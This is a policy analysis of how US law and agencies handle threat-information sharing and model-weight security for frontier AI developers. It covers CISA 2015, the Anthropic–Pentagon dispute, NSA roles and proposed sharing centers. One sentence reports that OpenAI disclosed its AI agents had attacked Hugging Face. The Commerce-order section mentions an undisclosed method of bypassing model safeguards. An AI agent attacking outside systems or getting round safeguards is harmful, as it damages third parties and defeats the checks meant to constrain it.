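Companies had good legal reasons to keep quiet about cyber threats before 2015. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) lists the risks of exposing trade secrets to competitors, inviting an antitrust investigation and being sued by shareholders. In May 2000, a group of financial firms that shared security warnings knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but didn't alert the relevant agencies. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices.

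Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers threat indicators and defensive measures that a company shares voluntarily with the government or with other companies. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and CNAS describe the main protections:

- Companies that exchange this information with one another are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so.
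- Nobody can sue a company for monitoring its own systems for security purposes.
- The public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.
- A company that shares information keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection.
- Agencies can't use the information against the company in regulatory proceedings.

Agencies may generally use what they receive only for cybersecurity, though the Act also lets them use it to pursue some crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft.

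The Act would only partly protect a developer whose weights had been stolen. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a description of the information that hackers took, so much of a breach report could qualify. But the protection covers sharing that information, not the breach itself, so a customer whose data leaked could still sue the developer for weak security.

A developer's protection from lawsuits also depends on which agency it reports to. According to CNAS, the strongest protection applies to information sent through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. Trump's memorandum did not put Homeland Security among the agencies in charge of the partnerships, so a developer that reports directly to NSA may not get full protection. Cleared defense contractors don't have this problem, because Congress separately protected them from lawsuits over their reports to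 the Pentagon.

Distillation is another gray area because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Opening thousands of accounts under false names probably goes beyond that, and businesses usually sign up under commercial terms, but a cautious lawyer would want a clearer answer. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the current definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share. He would still add distillation explicitly. CNAS notes that Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, last updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI.

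### Two lapses and a deadline in December

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has not agreed on a long-term renewal.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
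| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The February extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore covered, but they couldn't have known they would be when they shared it.

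The main obstacle to a long-term renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any such renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House put a renewal through 2035 into its version of the annual defense bill, along with new definitions for AI, and that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep the renewal. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill in July, and after the November elections The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated.

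In early December, negotiators were working on a stopgap budget that would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Earlier stopgaps extended the Act, so this one might too. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which would remove Paul as committee chair.

It is unclear how much the lapses have reduced sharing. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the Act expire would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. After the 2025 lapse, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the effect on sharing seemed limited. Daniel, a co-author of the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that weren't already sharing.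 Those would include an AI developer considering its first arrangement with NSA.

A further lapse could also affect a program close to the developers' work. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations warned House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that uses AI to help find and patch software flaws, depends on the Act's protections.

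### How official guidance treats antitrust

Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, so any regular exchange between them could raise antitrust concerns. In a 2014 joint statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust trouble, because the information is usually technical and reveals little to competitors about prices or output. Hersman cites the statement as a precedent for AI.

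The 2014 statement doesn't bind a court or stop a private company from suing. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies have less official advice on anything the statement doesn't cover.

The 2015 Act gives firmer protection, but it doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of price information, future plans or customer lists. The exclusion of customer lists is awkward for developers trying to stop distillation, because a list of accounts suspected of copying from Claude or ChatGPT might look like one. If several developers then banned everyone on the list, a banned company could call that a boycott. A developer could reduce the risk by sharing network addresses and patterns of use instead of names, and by deciding on its own whom to ban.

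This helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance. He also asked when information that a company voluntarily gives an agency could become public. (Meserole said he was not lobbying for particular policies, but the developers pay for his organization.)

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The developers' view of the government probably depends more on what happened to Anthropic in 2026 than on any guidance. During contract talks, the company asked the Pentagon not to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government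 normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on one, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

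The appeals court's reasoning could matter to any developer considering whether to report a breach. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. They accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

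Under that standard, a report that a foreign government had broken into a developer's training systems could be much stronger evidence of risk than a model's refusals. Pentagon rules give contractors some reassurance, because a reported incident is not by itself evidence of poor security. The 2015 Act keeps agencies from using shared information in regulatory proceedings, but a decision to stop buying from a company might not count as a regulatory proceeding.

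Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider its ruling, which they said would let this and later administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their filing. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead, said the day after Anthropic's share sale that companies supporting the military need to use AI for weapons work, so a supplier that forbids this is a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post, puts the shares at about $88 that morning, down from a first-day close of $97.17. They had already been falling, so Michael's remarks can't explain the whole drop.

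Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged during the dispute, although defense contractors became more cautious about using it. That is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon can make a commercial developer cooperate by threatening to stop buying from it.

### The order that took Mythos and Fable offline

A week after Trump signed the memorandum offering help to AI developers, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against one of them. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning off both models for every customer.

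Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing the models' safeguards. It disputed the decision, arguing that the bypass was narrow. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the department apparently issued the order because another company had told it about the loophole. If so, one company's report took another's best products off the market for 18 days. A developer that found a similar flaw in its own model would now have to consider whether reporting it could lead to the same result.

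The government's worry was reasonable, because Mythos 5 can find software flaws fast enough to help foreign hackers. Officials who believed its safeguards had failed might not have wanted to wait, but they had no established process for weighing the evidence with the company. Hersman, who wants much closer cooperation between the two sides, describes the government's handling as seemingly punitive and arbitrary and says trust is running low.

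Then in September Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so it doesn't look like a punishment for that disclosure. But the FTC can take action against companies that make false promises about security, so a developer that tells one agency about a theft will want to know whether the FTC will hear about it. The 2015 Act helps with this while it is in force, but only for shared indicators.

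### Ending contracts under section 3(b)

Section 3(b) of Trump's memorandum directs national security agencies to end, as far as the law allows, their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. One policy, in section 2, is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

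Under the memorandum, agencies can make exceptions for threat-intelligence sharing, testing and other critical work. An exception can last at most a year. The agency's head must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days of granting it, and the agency must apply "enhanced oversight". An agency could therefore keep exchanging warnings with a developer whose other contracts it had ended.

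The exception is up to the agency, and the developer has no right to it. It also matters mainly where sharing depends on a contract. A partnership under section 4(c) might not require a contract, but the Pentagon's sharing program and NSA's free services usually do. A developer that lost its last Pentagon contract could lose access to both, even though foreign hackers would want its weights as much as before.

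Section 2 could also conflict with good security. Shutting off a stolen key or replacing a model that someone has tampered with is a useful defense, but in a military system the memorandum would allow a developer to do this only on the government's terms. A developer could satisfy both the memorandum and its own security needs by running a separate copy for the military, but it would then have another copy of the weights to protect.

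### NSA as defender and user

The memorandum gives NSA the job of helping developers protect their models, and the agency also wants to use those models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models", according to DiMolfetta. Access could mean using a company's ordinary online service, running a copy inside a government network or testing a model's security.

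The agency already has an arrangement with Anthropic despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. DiMolfetta, citing the New York Times, writes that agency staff have used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

NSA also decides which new models qualify for a voluntary program under Trump's executive order of 2 June, partly through a classified test of their hacking skills. The order asked developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before their wider release. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complained that a company can "decline the program" but not the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

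These roles could come into conflict. If a developer accepted NSA's free penetration testing, the agency would hold a list of the weak points in the internal network of a company whose models it wants and whose releases it helps assess. Nothing suggests that NSA would misuse such a list, and contractors have accepted similar risks for years. But contractors don't usually argue publicly with the government about what the military may do with their products. Foreign customers might worry more than American ones, since many already suspect American technology companies of being too close to NSA.

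The agency's interest in the models also gives it a reason to protect them. If China stole Mythos, its hackers could use the model against the networks that NSA defends. To address the conflict, Hersman would keep shared threat data away from officials who might use it to punish companies, and away from foreign intelligence collection. She would also have companies leave out proprietary information and logs that identify users.

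### What developers have already agreed to

Developers have still asked for the government's help, as Anthropic did in its reply to the Financial Times. Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and noted that many developers already have voluntary arrangements with federal agencies.

The most developed arrangements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions of their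 models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. They cover xAI, which is not part of the Frontier Model Forum's private channel.

A model without safeguards is one of the most sensitive things a developer can give an outsider, so the agreements are good evidence that companies will trust at least some officials. The earlier agreements were also renegotiated and kept after the president and the center's mission changed.

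Still, they are weaker evidence about breaches. NIST describes testing and research and mentions no duty to report a theft. A developer that submits a model for testing chooses what to hand over and when, and a good result may reassure its customers. With a breach, the hackers determine the timing, and most of the benefit of reporting goes to competitors who receive the warning. The reporting company gets some help with its investigation, if the agency has people to spare, but has to rely on a legal shield that Congress renews a few months at a time. On these terms, developers will probably accept warnings, tests and engineering help, and report attacks that failed. They are much less likely to volunteer that someone has stolen their weights.

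## What has been proposed to add to the contractor model or replace it?

Officials and think tanks have mostly proposed new places to exchange information that AI developers could join without a defense contract. Fewer have proposed rules on how well developers must protect their models. The defense industry has both information sharing and security rules, since contractors that handle covered defense information must also meet the NIST security requirements.

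### An information-sharing center for AI companies

The White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It gave the job of creating the center to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Industries such as banking, water and health care already have ISACs, through which companies warn each other and the government about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of an industry.

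Companies usually join an ISAC because of their industry, not because they hold a contract or a clearance. An AI-ISAC could therefore admit xAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, and the resellers that sell access to distillers. Like other indicator sharing, it would help little against a hacking group that builds new tools to attack one developer.

The White House wanted the center to spread information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so it is meant to serve banks and power companies as much as AI developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making sure that the AI industry has representatives in the center.

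The center doesn't appear to exist yet. The last official news came in February 2026, in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Nick Andersen, who runs CISA's cybersecurity work, described a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't later set up its own. The Forum's six members already had a sharing agreement, which was nearly a year old by then.

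Developers could easily afford an ISAC's membership fees, but CISA may lack the people to do its part. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said of the agency, "They're down resources, and they don't have leadership." CISA also has no visible role in Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

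*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI a status the government reserves for industries whose failure would endanger the country. CISA would be the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. CSIS makes a similar recommendation because the status would bring developers threat intelligence and rapid help after an attack. Developers would qualify for help because of what they make, regardless of who their customers are.

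The status might also bring a duty to report. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious breaches within 72 hours, the same limit contractors have. The agency's 2024 draft covered most large companies in the existing sectors, including information technology, so the rule might cover the leading developers even if AI never becomes its own sector. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, and in February Andersen hoped for an announcement within weeks. The final wording will determine whether developers would have to report a theft of weights.

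### A clearinghouse for software flaws

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Pentagon as the Treasury's partners.

AI models now find so many software flaws that several organizations may scan the same program and report the same flaw. Gold Eagle collects the reports, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to fix first. Gold Eagle discloses flaws through a Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA already uses, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

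Gold Eagle could protect the first company that a hacking group attacks, which threat indicators can't do. If it finds a flaw in server-management software before a state's hackers use it, the software's maker can fix the flaw in time. AI developers run much of the same software as everyone else, so they could benefit without joining.

But Gold Eagle wouldn't warn a developer that a hacking group wants its weights, and it doesn't address stolen passwords, insiders or distillation. A fix protects only the customers who install it. Until the flaws are fixed, the clearinghouse's list of them would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

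Senator Mark Warner objected that companies could stay out. He called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen and said a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for the clearinghouse. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the part of the order on testing new models expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

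Experts thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). It is hard to judge how many companies joined because White House officials declined to name them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said only that the companies included developers of open-source AI models (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*).

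The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would use existing authorities and resources, so the government has promised it little new money. Much of the remaining burden falls on the people who write the fixes, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. AI has made flaws easier to find, but someone still has to repair each one without breaking the software.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed another kind of clearinghouse. Developers would tell agencies and other companies early when a model showed a dangerous new ability, so that defenders could prepare. The clearinghouse would mainly deal with what models can do to others, rather than with attacks on the developers themselves.

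### A classified center for AI threats

Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would handle the classified reports that Gold Eagle and an ISAC mostly wouldn't. Government analysts and company staff would compare intelligence about foreign governments and terrorists with what developers see on their own services, such as suspicious patterns of use and dangerous requests. The center would also test models in classified settings and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman models it on the National Counterterrorism Center because that center has legal authority to combine intelligence from several agencies. She would also have the companies help run the new center.

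A developer without a classified contract has the most to gain from this design. The center would provide secure rooms, classified computers and a way to get security clearances for a small core of company experts. But Hersman would have it start with biological weapons and leave most of the work on cyberattacks to other bodies. Companies would still report evidence that foreigners were targeting them, and those reports could cover attempts to steal model weights.

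She also wants "firewalls" to stop agencies using shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action", and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The Commerce Department's order that took two Anthropic models offline in June shows why developers might insist on these protections. But a complete ban on using shared data this way would be hard to defend. If a developer reported that hackers had stolen a model capable of writing new malware, officials would need to respond, and the response might hurt the company. A narrower rule could stop an agency from using the report against the company but let it act on evidence it found independently. Reporting would still be risky for the developer, because officials who had read the report would know where to look for such evidence.

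Aviation has used a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and has no power over pilots' licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, doesn't use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation staff now file roughly 100,000 reports a year.

AI developers couldn't stay anonymous as easily as pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about a stolen trillion-parameter model would narrow the source to a few companies even with the name removed. Hersman suggests mixing anonymized company data inside the center to reduce antitrust risk, but the other members could often guess whose data they were reading. Developers would therefore depend more on the ban on punishment than on anonymity.

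Export-control law is another obstacle. A developer that sends the center a finding related to weapons could break the law, so Hersman argues that saying nothing is now the safer choice. She thinks a fix may need legislation. She doesn't estimate the center's cost, but suggests that companies and agencies share it, partly by lending each other staff. She hoped officials would include the center in their 120-day work on Trump's memorandum. That deadline passed in October, and no agency appears to have announced a center.

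### Extending NSA's partnerships

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the proposal closest to the contractor model while the White House was still weighing its orders. Its paper *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, recommended that NSA's AI Security Center extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers, and to data centers and other places that hold model weights. Covering both could solve a problem with rented servers, where a cloud provider may receive a warning it can't pass on to the developer. Rosen is the former official who told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of SL3.

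Rosen and Covino would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub for information on AI risks. The office would combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies, then send warnings to agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. They also want model and cloud companies to set up an exchange for detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and they propose a reserve of vetted and cleared experts to help the government in a crisis. Their memo's main cost figure is at least $84 million a year for CAISI, less than half the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts.

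In *Beyond Corporate Promises*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says agencies can already give AI companies threat intelligence and security advice while the government works on the harder problem of protecting some model weights from state hackers. It says even developing the option to do that could take years, because developers have to guard the models while huge numbers of untrusted people use them. CSET wants CAISI and the intelligence agencies, especially NSA, to start exploring how to do it.

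CNAS is less confident that companies will keep sharing voluntarily as the drawbacks of openness grow. It wants the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system proves inadequate. Officials would first have to notice that the system had failed, and they can't tell a developer that hides a theft from one that hasn't had any. CNAS also recommends stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, which could help reveal hidden incidents, since the public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI from people who talked to a newspaper.

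These proposals would give a developer several more places to report a break-in, on top of the Forum and the developer's existing agreement with CAISI. That supports Meserole's request that Congress strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. He represents the companies that run one of those channels, but a small security team responding to an attack would probably agree with him.

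### What the law already requires of AI developers

The Pentagon sets a security standard for contractors' sensitive information, but no federal rule sets one for a developer's commercial weights. Congress has ordered a framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, but the department hasn't published it. The European Union, California and New York have rules that apply to developers more directly.

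| Rules | Required security | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract clause | A fixed list of NIST requirements, for systems with covered defense information | 72 hours, if the theft affects one of those systems | No set amount, but contractors risk losing work or being sued |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection of the model and the buildings and equipment that hold it, against attackers the developer must identify | 5 days, for a serious breach | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
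| California's SB 53 | A published plan, which the developer must follow | 15 days, but only if the theft causes death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published plan, as in California | 72 hours, probably with a similar condition about harm | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules come closest to a baseline. The AI Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts measures such as restricted access to unreleased weights, encryption and independent testing, or equally effective alternatives. The code exempts models weaker than one anyone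 can download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The attackers named in the code are roughly those at SL3, and security assessments reportedly place OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level now. Developers must also prepare for other attackers they expect, and a company that publicly calls state hackers a threat would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, which fits awkwardly with the code's requirement to protect against insiders. Much will depend on how strictly the European Commission interprets "adequate".

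California's law requires large developers to publish a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft, though they can leave out details that would help attackers. The state can penalize a developer that breaks its own plan, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan. The fines are also small for companies this large, at most $1 million per violation. Europe could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion.

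New York largely copied California's approach but chose a shorter reporting deadline. According to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, IAPS has written a single reporting standard to cover the European, Californian and New York rules on the risks of models that developers use internally. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a national framework based on what the state laws have in common. If Congress followed that advice closely, the national rule on security might be a duty to publish a plan and follow it, which OpenAI already has to do in California.

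### Whether to make stronger protection compulsory

Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, told the Financial Times that the government should make developers do more (Free Press Journal, 2026).

Her view has some economic support, because a theft can cost the country more than it costs the company. Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $500 million and the United States $10 billion, and that controls costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The controls would save the country $1 billion a year on average, but the developer wouldn't buy them because they would save it only $50 million.

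Researchers at RAND have described several ways to get developers to comply with security standards. The government could enforce standards on companies that develop high-risk models, or approve developers for federal use. Companies could form a consortium that certifies its members. Developers could also regulate themselves, with more government help on standards, intelligence and technical expertise, which is roughly what Trump's memorandum offers.

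Approval for federal use is closest to the contractor model and would share its weakness, because a developer could avoid it by giving up federal sales. Direct enforcement would reach every developer, but the Pentagon's experience suggests it can be slow. The Pentagon announced its certification scheme for contractors in 2019, and the scheme's outside assessments are now on hold.

The main argument against strict controls is that they slow research, as Rosen acknowledges even though she wants better security. A researcher on an isolated network can't simply download a new software tool, and may have to wait for permission to see another team's results. These delays would matter to the government too if they let Chinese developers catch up.

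The case for the controls depends on how much they slow research and how much they reduce the chance of theft. Rosen and Covino put China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If controls slowed American research by 10%, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a lead of 7.5 months would last about six years, other things being equal. Assuming a theft would wipe out the whole lead at once, the controls would save more time than they lost, on average, if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than roughly 16 percentage points. If they slowed research by 25%, they would have to cut that chance by more than roughly 40 points.

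The 16-point figure is probably too low, because a stolen model is only a copy and the thief still has to build the next one. But a state could use stolen weights to attack American networks, which a count of research months leaves out. No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much its security controls slow its researchers, so outsiders cannot tell whether 10% or 25% is closer.

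A compulsory security baseline could start with model weights, because controls on them would probably slow research less than controls on algorithmic secrets. Applying the same rule to every developer would also remove one reason to put off security measures, since a company that slowed itself down alone would lose ground to its American competitors.

### Isolated facilities in the manner of nuclear laboratories

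The most demanding proposal is to protect the most dangerous models the way the government protects nuclear secrets, with isolated networks, guarded buildings and vetted staff. Arnold would reserve this for high-risk models, such as those that can plan and make decisions on their own, and leave low-risk ones mostly unregulated. For models in between, he would require safety testing and have the state enforce secrecy around weights and new methods. Government auditors would check the data centers, and the government would share the cost. Arnold acknowledges that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, so work would have to start before anyone knew which models needed them. Customers still need access to commercial models, so Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot to test how far a heavily protected data center could serve users, and at what cost.

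CSIS points out that even the nuclear laboratories' classified systems, which run on isolated networks, can suffer cyberattacks, and that the unclassified research systems around them are more exposed. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, though there was no known loss of classified information. An AI developer that tried to work this way would have to either move most of its researchers inside the isolated network or leave its methods outside, where the researchers work. Isolation looks most practical for the weights of an unreleased model, because the model has no customers to serve yet and its theft would give away the most.
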